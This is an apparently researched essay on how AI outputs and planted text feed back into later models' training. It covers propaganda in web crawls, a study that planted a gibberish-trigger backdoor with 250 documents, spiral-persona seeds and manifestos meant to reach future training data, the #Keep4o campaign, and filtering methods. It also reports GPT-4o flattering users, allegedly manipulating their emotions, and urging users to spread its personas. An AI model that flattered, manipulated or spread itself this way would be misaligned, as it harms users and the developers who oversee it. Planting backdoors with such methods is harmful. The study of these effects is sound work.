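The Glassbridge articles failed because their text appears only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it archived the pages without the text. It did capture Glassbridge's press releases, which were plain text.

The RT article must have been in Llama's training data in some form, but nobody has shown the same for articles from the Pravda network. DFRLab reads the Doppelgänger result as evidence that archived pages don't always end up in a model's training data. That is plausible, but a model can also train on a page without being able to reproduce it. A model is most likely to reproduce text verbatim if the text appeared many times in its training data, and each of Doppelgänger's 10,000 pages may have appeared only once.

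Even for the RT article, the test shows that the model memorized text, not that it adopted the article's claims. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it would probably also continue the opening of an article debunking the biolabs story. DFRLab didn't ask a chatbot built on Llama whether the laboratories exist, as most users would. Its forecast that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future models is therefore a guess about how the pages would affect a chatbot's answers. Its statement that only a full retraining can fix a contaminated model is also too strong. Tice and colleagues scattered documents about bad AI through pre-training data and found that ordinary post-training removed the documents' effect.

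The network's claims could also reach training sets through more reputable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, most of them in Russian or Ukrainian. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* found that a wide range of other websites cite the network, and that search engines treat a link as a sign of trust even when the page containing it refutes the claim. For training, the text around a link matters more than the link itself, because a developer who blocks every Pravda site will still train on a Pravda claim if a Wikipedia article repeats it in its own words. NewsGuard similarly points out that removing the network's copies would leave the original Russian outlets in the data.

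### Why 250 documents can be enough

Forty thousand pages are a tiny share of billions, but a model can learn some things from far fewer. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues pre-trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of malicious documents. At every size, about 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared, a narrow behaviour that was harmless in itself.

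In this experiment, the same 250 documents worked on both the smallest model, trained on 6 billion tokens, and the largest, trained on 260 billion, even though they made up a share of the largest model's data that was over 40 times smaller. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, too, the number of documents mattered rather than their share. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data.

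Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* cautions that such poisoning isn't a "total hijacking" of a model. A commenter there gives a plausible reason why a handful of samples is enough. If a phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, nothing else teaches the model what should follow it, so adding billions of words about other subjects doesn't weaken what it learned.

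This also suggests why it is harder to change a model's broad values. If only 250 documents contain a rare phrase, the model learns what follows that phrase from them alone. But if 250 documents argue that flattering people is kind, and a million others bear on how honest to be with people, the 250 make up only 0.025% of the relevant evidence. Reaching even 10% would take about 111,000 documents arguing for flattery, and more as the web grows.

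Post-training is a second obstacle, because developers train their models to be honest and polite and to refuse harmful requests. They can't train away a response to a rare phrase they don't know about. To shift a model's general behavior, Tice and colleagues used millions of documents about good AI, which made up about 1% of the training text. But they didn't look for the smallest number that would work, so the difference between that number and the number needed to plant a response to a rare phrase may be smaller than these figures suggest.

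Another commenter on the Hackaday article proposed such an experiment, in which a hundred people would set traps for crawlers and fill them with random text praising snakes. It would probably fail before any model was trained on the text, since the filters used to build FineWeb removed nearly all the pages from a similar trap.

Obscure factual claims are probably harder to plant in a model than rare phrases but easier than broad values. A model may train on only a handful of pages about a laboratory in Armenia, and if most of them come from one network, there will be few others with a different account. Training data probably has data voids like those Alyukov and colleagues found in search results. If so, a campaign like Pravda has a better chance of teaching a model a false detail about a little-known place than of making it sympathetic to the Kremlin. It may also have a better chance in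 languages with less text online, as DFRLab expects.

The experiment doesn't show how propagandists could get text into training data, because Souly and colleagues put their documents there directly, bypassing crawlers and filters. Their largest model was also about a thirtieth the size of the Llama model that DFRLab tested, and nobody has published the same test on a frontier model.

### Spiral personas

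Some chatbot users publish text for future models because they believe, or half believe, that they are helping the chatbot. The fullest account is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Lopez searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and did so by hand because she feared that AI might sabotage the work. She kept finding users, nearly always of GPT-4o, who announced that the chatbot had "awakened" and then began to post on behalf of this character. She calls such a character a spiral persona because so many of them write about spirals, along with recursion and consciousness. The user's earlier interests fade from the account, and the chatbot is soon writing most of the posts.

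Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden surge at the start of April. She suspects that OpenAI's update of 27 March caused the surge, which fits the New York Times account that the late-March version was already too flattering. Many people blamed the flattering update that OpenAI released in late April and withdrew within days, but the surge began before that update.

The users publish several kinds of text:

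- "Seeds" are short prompts that make a chatbot adopt a spiral persona. Users spread them for other people to try.
- "Spores" are longer files that describe one particular persona, so that a user can restore it in a new conversation or in another company's model.
- Manifestos expound the personas' beliefs, which Lopez calls Spiralism. She reports that many of them have the explicit purpose of getting Spiralism into the training data of the next generation of models.

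The intent is documented for at least some manifestos. Lopez doesn't trace any of these texts into a crawl or a training set, although posts on public forums and personal websites could easily end up in both. She tried a few of the seeds on ChatGPT after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, and about half the time they produced the right kind of persona. So a seed can work on a newer model, but it works as part of the prompt. The model's weights don't change, and the persona is gone when the user starts a new conversation without the seed.

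Her evidence has other limits. She gives no counts, and she searched for accounts that fitted a pattern, so her cases seem more alike than a random sample would. She withholds the users' names to protect them, so readers can't easily check her reading of a case. The timing of the surge is the strongest part of her evidence, because her way of searching is unlikely to have produced a jump in one particular month.

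Lopez considers several explanations for personas' apparent attempts to reach future models, including that they are lonely beings seeking company or that they are making a clumsy first attempt at a takeover. She thinks the behaviour most likely spreads because it happens to prompt people to spread it, without anyone or anything having planned it.

The simplest explanation is that the chatbot is playing a role and people are sharing the script. Much of what Lopez reports fits this. Users often try to bring about the "awakening". Seeds describe the character they are meant to produce. The few personas that oppose Spiralism seem to be copying their users' views. She argues that the common themes arose independently, citing some users who were upset to find what they took for their own insights in other people's posts. But those users were all talking to the same model, which will tend to produce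 similar text in similar conversations even if no persona spreads from one person to another.

A commenter on the post objected that Lopez had left out what the users believe. Someone who thinks that a conscious being is in distress, and that posting its words will help, is acting out of ordinary kindness, though the act is probably misguided. The commenter compared her approach to describing Christianity as a strange text that infects people and makes them build large halls, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Another commenter defended the approach because such ideas can spread whether or not they are true. Lopez replied that many users do act out of altruism and curiosity, but that the chatbot also feeds their sense of being special, and that the relationship can be parasitic even when the user is willing.

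*Persona Parasitology*, a later post that develops Lopez's idea, notes that seeding will happen even if nobody intends it, as long as developers train on text that current personas have produced. Crawlers collect sincere manifestos and jokes alike. The post also suggests that this route may be slow to improve, because people who write for training data must wait months for a new model and even then can't tell which text made a difference. By contrast, people who share seeds find out within a day which ones work, so the effective ones spread.

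One way to test whether the manifestos have had any effect would be to compare models whose training data end before April 2025 with models from the same developers whose data end later, counting how often each produces a spiral persona without a seed. The test would have to use base models, because developers may since have trained their chatbots not to encourage such users. Lopez recommends that developers keep Spiralism out of their training data. Some of the texts would be easy to filter out because they share distinctive symbols and vocabulary, but *Persona Parasitology* predicts that a filter would favour subtler versions that it misses.

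### Stories written for future models

Other people try to make future models better behaved by publishing stories in which an AI system acts well, or essays addressed to the models that may train on them. Their intent is the easiest to establish because they state it. It is unknown whether their texts have entered any model's training data, and no published test links a change in a released model to these texts.

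The experiment by Tice and colleagues gives some support to the idea that people can shape future models by publishing text. In it, documents about good AI had a large effect that mostly survived post-training. But the researchers had advantages that a volunteer lacks. Their documents didn't have to get past a filter, they chose how much text to add, and they could write about the situations that the test would cover.

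The amount of text needed is a serious problem for volunteers. One per cent of the training text in that experiment was about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 40,000 novels of 100,000 words each. For a model trained on 20 times as much text, the same share would be 800,000 novels. If the number of documents matters more than their share, as it did for the gibberish, far fewer might be enough. Nobody has tested whether number or share matters more for stories about good behaviour, and whether the project makes sense largely depends on the answer. Share seems likely to matter, because the stories would compete with the large amount of text already on the web about how machines behave.

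A few original stories that people copy and discuss may reach more training sets than thousands that nobody reads. The RT article that Llama could recite was in Common Crawl at least 17 times. Language models wrote the documents for the experiment and can also write thousands of novels cheaply, but mass-produced stories resemble each other, and developers such as Meta remove duplicates and score pages for quality before training.

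Volunteers also can't control when a model is trained on their text. Tice and colleagues got nearly the same benefit from a tenth as much text when they added it at the very end of pre-training. A developer who wants to train its models on stories about well-behaved AI can generate them and add them at whatever stage works best. Volunteers are therefore most likely to influence the models of smaller developers who train on public web archives and filter them lightly, the same developers that DFRLab considers most exposed to Pravda.

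## What did the campaign to keep GPT-4o change?

People who want to shape future models can also put pressure on the company that trains them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, thousands of users protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. They won six more months of access to GPT-4o, and OpenAI says their complaints also changed how its later models talk. Only the change to later models is part of a feedback loop, and it is much harder to measure than the extended access.

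### Six more months

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. It had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users flooded a Reddit question session with Sam Altman to ask for it back, according to the Chinese technology news site ITHome (2026). Altman soon agreed that paying subscribers could keep it, and said OpenAI would watch how much people used older models before deciding how long to offer them. GPT-4o returned within days.

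In September, users who had selected the restored GPT-4o noticed that another model was replying when they raised emotional subjects. Those who valued GPT-4o's warmth lost it in the conversations where it mattered most to them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the system might switch models mid-conversation on sensitive topics, and described this as a safety measure. Paying users complained in a petition, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, that OpenAI had promised to keep GPT-4o in the model menu.

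On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reports that during a live interview with Altman in early February, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Altman didn't mention the retirement, but said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". In the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the campaign's organisers called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, and on 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes.

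After that, business and education customers could still use GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular purpose, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could also use several versions of GPT-4o through the API, the paid service that connects OpenAI's models to other companies' software. The API dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, and OpenAI added the last one in October 2026.

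| Version of GPT-4o | Shutdown date | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| In ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | None |
| In ChatGPT, second removal | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| API, "chatgpt-4o-latest" | 17 February 2026 | 3 months |
| API, May 2024 version | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
| API, August and November 2024 versions | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. In a thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum, a user complained that the January 2027 date came "without required notice".

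The campaigners cared most about chatgpt-4o-latest, the version people talked to in ChatGPT. Wu notes that in March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to preserve that version's improvements in a dated release, which developers could have kept using. OpenAI never published that release, and the newest dated version is from November 2024. The model people had protested to keep therefore disappeared from public use by early April 2026, though the API still offered older versions of GPT-4o.

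### Who protested, and why

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts that used the campaign's hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work. One creative professional called losing it without notice a "huge blow to business". About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often to a named character. One user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

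These shares look small partly because 59% of the posts fit none of Lai's ten categories. Among the posts that fit at least one, about two-thirds expressed attachment to GPT-4o and just under a third expressed dependence on it for work.

Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned these individual complaints into a collective protest about rights. In her search of the posts' wording, 27.7% of those that mentioned lost choice also used language about rights, consent or having a say, compared with 14.9% of the others. The two groups showed no such clear difference in expressions of grief and attachment.

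The gap came largely from 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", of which 16 also used the language of rights. In 41 posts that described the loss of choice less harshly, 14.6% used the language of rights, the same rate as in posts that barely mentioned the loss. Lai treats this pattern as suggestive. Sixteen posts are very few, and some may come from the same person. The study also can't show that feeling forced led people to argue about rights, since someone inclined to make that argument will probably choose words like "forced" anyway.

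People's later demands do fit her interpretation. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages, published by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to sort them. Of the posts that contained a demand, 42% included one for access to GPT-4o, 46% included one for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 21% included an objection to interventions such as the switching between models. A post could contain several demands. Wu has so far checked only the sorting of people's reasons, by comparing it with one human coder's on 200 posts, so the figures for demands are provisional.

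Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 150 posts from the first two days and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, suggesting that Japanese users were more likely to describe the change as a broken relationship, while English-speaking users turned to protest and jokes. The sample is small and mostly from X, so it can't show whether the gap comes from culture or from other differences between the two groups. Naito may also have missed some attachment in the English posts, since 32% of them could not be classified, many because they were memes and in-jokes.

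Naito argues more broadly that once many users are attached to a model, they experience a change to its behaviour as losing a companion, so a developer has only a limited time to fix safety problems easily. The reaction to the switching in September fits this argument, because users were protesting against a safety measure. But OpenAI kept the measure and later retired the model, so users' attachment made the changes harder without preventing them.

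It is also unclear how much of the campaign's text GPT-4o wrote. The model had been generating requests for users to spread some of its personas. Naito removed posts that seemed to be AI-written, but Lai kept posts from automated accounts.

### What changed in the successors

OpenAI says the feedback "directly shaped" two models, the first of which was GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes changes to the models themselves as well as new settings.

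Both new models had a warmer tone by default. OpenAI illustrated this with replies to someone who had spilled coffee before a meeting and worried about looking like an idiot. GPT-5 reassured the user, then suggested carrying a stain remover and keeping a spare top at work. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons for longer, gave only reassurance, including the claim that such moments make people more likeable. GPT-5 had also complimented the user, so the difference in warmth is one of degree.

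OpenAI gave users more control over ChatGPT's style. It renamed two of the preset personalities, "Listener" to "Friendly" and "Robot" to "Efficient", and added "Professional", "Candid" and "Quirky". It also began testing controls for warmth, length and emoji use. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo says a preset changes the style of the answers but not the model's capabilities.

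A new default matters more to the feedback loop than a new preset, because a preset mainly affects the people who choose it. A warmer default reaches everyone, and their ratings and conversations can then influence the next model. A preset's effects can still spread beyond its users, as the Nerdy preset's goblin references did.

It is uncertain how much of the new warmth came from the campaign. In its November announcement, OpenAI cited feedback from users who wanted AI to be enjoyable to talk to, but didn't mention GPT-4o. The company made the link to GPT-4o's supporters two months later, in the retirement post. It hasn't disclosed how user feedback entered training or how it weighed the campaign against other users' complaints about GPT-5. The company was also trying to raise daily use at the time, which could have led it to make the model warmer without any campaign.

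The campaigners could not get back the model they knew, and OpenAI may not have been able to recreate it. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports an OpenAI developer's explanation that a model's personality varies randomly between training runs. Retraining from scratch would therefore probably not reproduce GPT-4o, but if OpenAI kept the weights, it could get closer by fine-tuning a newer model on GPT-4o's answers. Nothing public suggests that it did. It seems to have trained for qualities its staff could name, such as warmth, but a user who missed "Rui" had lost much more than warmth.

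GPT-5.1 stayed in ChatGPT for only four months, until 11 March 2026, so any lasting effect of the campaign must have reached later models through the training examples, rewards or goals that OpenAI reused.

### Were users defending something worth keeping?

Some users clearly got help from GPT-4o. On Change.org's *4o* page, a writer with a spinal cord injury says the model kept track of drafts and made it possible to write again. ITHome cites a Forbes report that some autistic users relied on it to sort out their feelings and put them into words. OpenAI said that some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work to another model. On this reading, OpenAI learned from the campaign about benefits that its tests had missed, and the successors improved as a result.

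The opposite reading is that a small, attached group pushed the successors back towards a trait that OpenAI had been trying to reduce. In November 2025, an OpenAI technical staff member who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and said he hoped it would die soon. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, he apologised for the wording but stood by his reasoning. He argued that training on human feedback had made GPT-4o so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement, which made the campaign evidence of the problem.

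This argument proves too little, because people also protest when a company withdraws a tool they have good reasons to rely on. A better test would be whether GPT-4o's supporters would accept a model that was just as warm but told them when they were wrong. If they would, then they missed the warmth, and a developer could provide that without the flattery.

There is some evidence that a model can become warmer without becoming less safe for people in distress. Both GPT-5.1 models had become warmer, but their results on OpenAI's mental-health test differed. In the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant, the faster and more widely used model, did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, though still better than the August version. GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor. *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, a commentary on LessWrong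 ("glazing" is slang for lavish flattery), points out that the new models also did worse on emotional reliance, but that the changes OpenAI made between August and October were much bigger.

These tests can't settle the dispute. They use long, difficult conversations that already contain bad replies from past models, and they cover things like responses to delusions or unhealthy dependence. None of them measures flattery directly. Willison also complained that OpenAI gives very little detail about what the tests contain.

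It is also unclear whether the successors were as cold as people said. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, found no earlier published study that measured such claims. Its title suggests that a loss of empathy does not explain the complaints. The paper interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities, but Lai's workflow complaints show that it was at least partly about abilities.

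### How small was the minority?

OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners replied that free users could not choose it, and that for months the system had been moving subscribers to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand.

The first objection matters a lot because only paying users could choose GPT-4o. If one daily user in twenty pays for ChatGPT (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could have chosen GPT-4o. Even 0.1% is also a large number of people. For every 100 million daily users, it is 100,000 people, far more than the 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection.

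Even so, 2% is a small minority, and the people who cared most about GPT-4o were also the most likely to switch back by hand. OpenAI was probably right that most use had moved to newer models, but this doesn't show that most people preferred them. OpenAI had chosen which model appeared first and which conversations to redirect, and those choices helped produce the figure it then used to justify retiring GPT-4o.

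### Pressure from the courts

While the campaigners asked for more of GPT-4o's manner, other people were suing OpenAI over it. Families began suing in August 2025, and in November plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits together. They allege that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions during long conversations.

The lawsuits are also feedback from deployment, but they push successors in the opposite direction from the campaign. They give a company reason to redirect emotional conversations and train the next model to be more careful, even if many subscribers object. OpenAI's retirement post mentions low use and better successors but not the lawsuits, so it's unclear whether legal risk influenced the decision.

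### Calls to release the weights

As it became clear that GPT-4o would not return to ChatGPT, campaigners began to ask for less. On 2 February 2026, some of them launched a petition for OpenAI to release the model's weights under a non-commercial research licence, so that others could preserve and study it. The petition has collected 472 signatures. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation asked for the weights of the March 2025 version under a licence that would allow almost any use. If OpenAI wouldn't agree to that yet, the coalition asked it to at least promise not to delete the weights.

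The coalition's main argument is that OpenAI's 2024 safety report rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological weapons and acting autonomously. But none of these categories covers emotional manipulation, the subject of the lawsuits. According to the New York Times, the March 2025 version was also already too flattering. Publishing the weights would let anyone run the model indefinitely, post its writing online or train other models on its answers, and OpenAI could not withdraw it if the harms proved serious. A promise not to delete the weights would avoid these risks.

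Anthropic made such a promise in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and asks about their preferences for future models, though it doesn't promise to act on the answers.

The original petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which dates from April 2025, had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. Most of them came before or around the model's retirement. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) gives a count of 21,900 for mid-February, and the total had reached 23,689 by May. ITHome reports that OpenAI has not responded to the requests for the model's weights.

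## How much do developers filter out?

The campaign for GPT-4o could influence later models only through OpenAI's decisions, and the same is true of ratings, logged chats and web pages. The developer decides whose conversations to use, which to keep and which web pages to discard. The rules about conversations are public, but outsiders know far less about the other decisions.

### Whose chats can a developer use?

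The chatbot's half of a conversation matters most for the feedback loop. In its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, OpenAI lists "the model's responses" along with users' prompts and files as material it may use to improve its models. This is the default for everyone on a Free, Plus or Pro plan, according to *What if I want to keep my history on*. Users can turn this default setting off to keep new conversations out of training, or use Temporary Chat for a single conversation.

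In August 2025, Anthropic introduced a similar setting that let people on its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether their chats and coding sessions would help train Claude (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). If they agreed, Anthropic would keep the data for five years instead of 30 days. After 8 October 2025, existing users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic presents this as a free choice, but ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that allows training "unless you opt out".

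Google's Gemini chatbot has a setting called Keep Activity. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google trains its models on saved activity, and human reviewers read some of it. In March 2025, Google said that the activity setting it then used was on by default for adults. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that such settings are on by default in every consumer chatbot its writer could think of.

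| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | On unless the user switches it off | User must choose | On by default for adults (March 2025) |
| Chats that stay out | Temporary Chat | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |
| Business customers | Out unless they opt in | Out | May have different terms |
| What may still get in after an opt-out | Earlier chats | Rated chats, and chats flagged for safety review | Rated chats, and anonymised data |

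No company seems to have published how many people opt out. Most people leave default settings alone, so this filter probably removes only a small share of consumer chats. It removes a far larger share of business use. The remaining data therefore probably leans towards private life, where people are especially likely to reward a chatbot for taking their side.

At Anthropic and Google, chats can be used for training despite an opt-out if the user rates a response. Anthropic explains in *Is my data used for model training?* that when someone presses a thumbs button, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Google collects the rating along with the last 24 hours of the user's chats. If the woman with the dense bread has opted out but gives a thumbs-up to the answer that flattered her, that conversation can enter training while forty unrated ones about flour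 and ovens can't, so the opt-out makes her contribution both smaller and less typical.

Opting out also takes effect slowly. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* says that a user's data will stay in models already trained and in training already under way, but that future training runs will exclude the user's stored chats. OpenAI promises only to exclude new conversations.

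### Choosing among the logs

Permission only makes a chat eligible, and developers then choose what to learn from it. Outsiders rarely see this step, but *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, they summarise what the user wanted, then rate several versions of the chatbot's reply from one to seven. OpenAI wants them to steer ChatGPT away from sycophancy, emojis and "AI-speak". According to Tom's Hardware, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...".

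These reviewers are doing something that users' ratings don't do reliably, which is to mark flattery down. If 10% of a model's answers flatter, and the reviewers' scores mean that flattering answers survive half as often as plain ones, the next model will flatter in about 5% of its answers. After three such rounds the figure is 1.4%, provided nothing else in training pushes the other way. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the retraining formula with k = 0.5 and no human text.)

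Project Lily's reviewers mostly judge style. They don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, so OpenAI presumably checks facts elsewhere. One reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. It isn't known which model is trained on the ratings.

Anthropic also uses reviewers, but only for users who have the training setting on, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language report. Google's reviewers also suggest better answers, which the company uses to improve later responses. If a reviewer edits a chatbot's answer instead of writing a new one, the result is still partly the chatbot's and keeps any habits the reviewer didn't notice.

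### Cleaning the web

Developers clean crawled pages in several ways, and each leaves a different gap.

The simplest filter removes duplicates. One common method breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and treats two documents as copies if they share most of their runs. It catches a chatbot's answer that has been pasted into fifty forums, but misses lightly reworded copies. A 100-word answer contains 96 such runs. If someone replaces every tenth word, the two versions share only 50 of their 142 distinct runs, or 35%, and filters typically require about twice that. Chatbots rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so most of their text survives this filter.

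Quality filters, as the FineWeb-Edu and GneissWeb examples suggested, may even favour AI prose. That leaves classifiers built specifically to recognise AI writing. Suppose 24 of every 100 crawled pages contain AI text, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly rejecting 1% of human pages. The AI share of what remains is

2.4 / (2.4 + 75.24) = 3.1%

If the classifier catches only half of the AI text, because people have edited it or a newer model wrote it, the share is about 14%. Wikipedia's editor guidance, *Signs of AI writing*, warns of both problems and says that detectors do better than chance but have "non-trivial error rates". The 1% of human pages lost will tend to be by people who happen to write like a chatbot.

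A watermark would be more reliable, because the model leaves it on purpose. In one well-known design, the software uses a secret key to sort the possible next words into two halves, "green" and "red", with a new split after every word, and it nudges the model towards green. Readers notice nothing. Someone with the key counts the green words G among T words and computes

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Text without a watermark should be about half green. If 130 words out of 200 are green, the z-score is 4.2, which happens by luck less than once in 50,000 texts. This makes the test more reliable than any detector that guesses from style. But 13 green words out of 20, the same proportion, happens by luck more than one time in ten, so a short forum post can't be checked this way. Paraphrasing also removes the watermark, and a developer can't detect a rival's watermark without the rival's key. Anybody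 running an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark off.

Researchers who publish test questions for AI models put a marker string, often called a canary string, in the file and ask developers to drop any document that contains it from their training data. The string is a long, unique sequence of characters, so it is easy to find and causes almost no false alarms. But it protects only the copies that include it, and a blogger who quotes a few of the questions will usually leave it out. Developers can also ignore the request. The string can also be used to detect whether a model trained on such a document, since a model that can recite it must have trained on text containing it.

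Finally, a developer can filter by date. Text from before November 2022 can't contain ChatGPT's replies, and Common Crawl records when it collected each page, so a developer doesn't need to trust the date printed on it. A model trained only on that text would know nothing about later events. OpenAI evidently isn't willing to accept that limitation in full, because GPT-6 Astra's crawl ran until May 2026.

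### Does filtering change the model?

Filtering pre-training data can keep a model from learning specific knowledge, and the effect can be hard to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dual-use biology (knowledge that could help make weapons as well as medicines) from pre-training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and did no worse on unrelated tests. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods could withstand.

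The filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. So pre-training filters don't stop a model from using information it retrieves, and they wouldn't stop someone from pasting a seed for a spiral persona into a new conversation.

Tice and colleagues later showed that filtering can change a model's choices as well as its knowledge, but their other results suggest that a model may benefit from some examples of what to avoid.

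Weapons biology is easier to filter out than flattery because the knowledge is specialised, comes from relatively few documents, and is hard for a model to work out from unrelated text. Flattery is so common in human writing that a model trained without any chatbot text would still know how to flatter, and reinforcement learning could then encourage it to do so.

### The case that curation breaks the loop

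Nothing enters a model's training unless its developer allows it. OpenAI chose to add the thumbs signal to GPT-4o's training, to reward playful language and to reuse rollouts as examples. It could reverse each decision, and it did withdraw the GPT-4o update and filter mentions of goblins out of later training data. On this view, the feedback loop is real but not mysterious, because developers choose which outputs to reuse and can discard bad ones.

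The filters don't have to be perfect, either. With the classifier that left AI text on 3.1% of pages, the tipping-point formula implies that a trait would feed its own growth only if selection favoured it more than 32 to one. With the poor classifier, which left 14%, the threshold is about seven to one. Both figures assume the worst case, in which all the remaining AI text came from the new model's direct predecessor. Selection that strong is hard to imagine on the open web. It is easier to imagine in post-training, where a developer may reuse mostly model-written answers, but developers also have the most control at that stage.

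A developer can also test the finished model. If tests show that it flatters users more than the old model did, the developer can hold back the release without knowing what caused the change.

Filtering depends on developers knowing what to look for. OpenAI searched for goblins and only later found raccoons and pigeons, and lists of numbers can pass on a preference that no reader would detect in them. Testing the finished model has the same weakness, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it had no test for sycophancy. Developers can use curation to break the loop for any trait they have identified, but the filters' effect on other traits is accidental.

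Aaron Snoswell, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, doubts that companies can simply filter out AI-generated text, and points out that they already spend a lot of time and money cleaning the data they scrape.

### When paid humans hand in chatbot text

Developers buy human writing and human judgments partly because the web can no longer guarantee either. They can't guarantee these either.

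Much of the recent discussion goes back to a New Scientist report in which people paid to train AI models admitted using chatbots for the work. According to HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarises it, one worker, "Alice", thinks the practice is widespread. Every company she had worked for forbade it and tried to catch people, but she doubts they can stop it. She tells the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing and says only the most careless get caught. "Bob" used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job that involved catching others. His employer took screenshots of workers' computers at random moments, and some people had ChatGPT open in another tab. "Carol" began by asking a model to check her work for mistakes and ended up passing everything through one. She uses one model to write test scenarios and another to write the accompanying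 files.

The report relies on interviews with a few anonymous workers and didn't measure how common the practice is. A Planet Earth and Beyond blog post, *"AI Inbreeding" Is Making An Already Bad Problem Even Worse*, goes further, treating the report as showing that the industry's push for human data is feeding models their own output. That may be happening to some extent, but the interviews can't show how much.

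The figure people usually cite comes from an older study, described in *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets*. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that workers had used AI for between 33% and 46% of the work, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. The study included only 44 workers, took place early in ChatGPT's life, and used a task that chatbots do well, so it is a poor guide to how much specialists use AI when they earn more than $50 an hour, the reported rate on Project Lily.

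For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and a person who had used AI showed what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, a company that supplies such workers, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

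The instructions for reviewers who check other contractors' work on a project for OpenAI tell them not to use AI detectors, because "they are not reliable", and to look instead for repeated words, chatbot-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Detectors may still be useful for data curation, because a false alarm can cost a contractor their income but does almost no harm when it affects one web page among billions.

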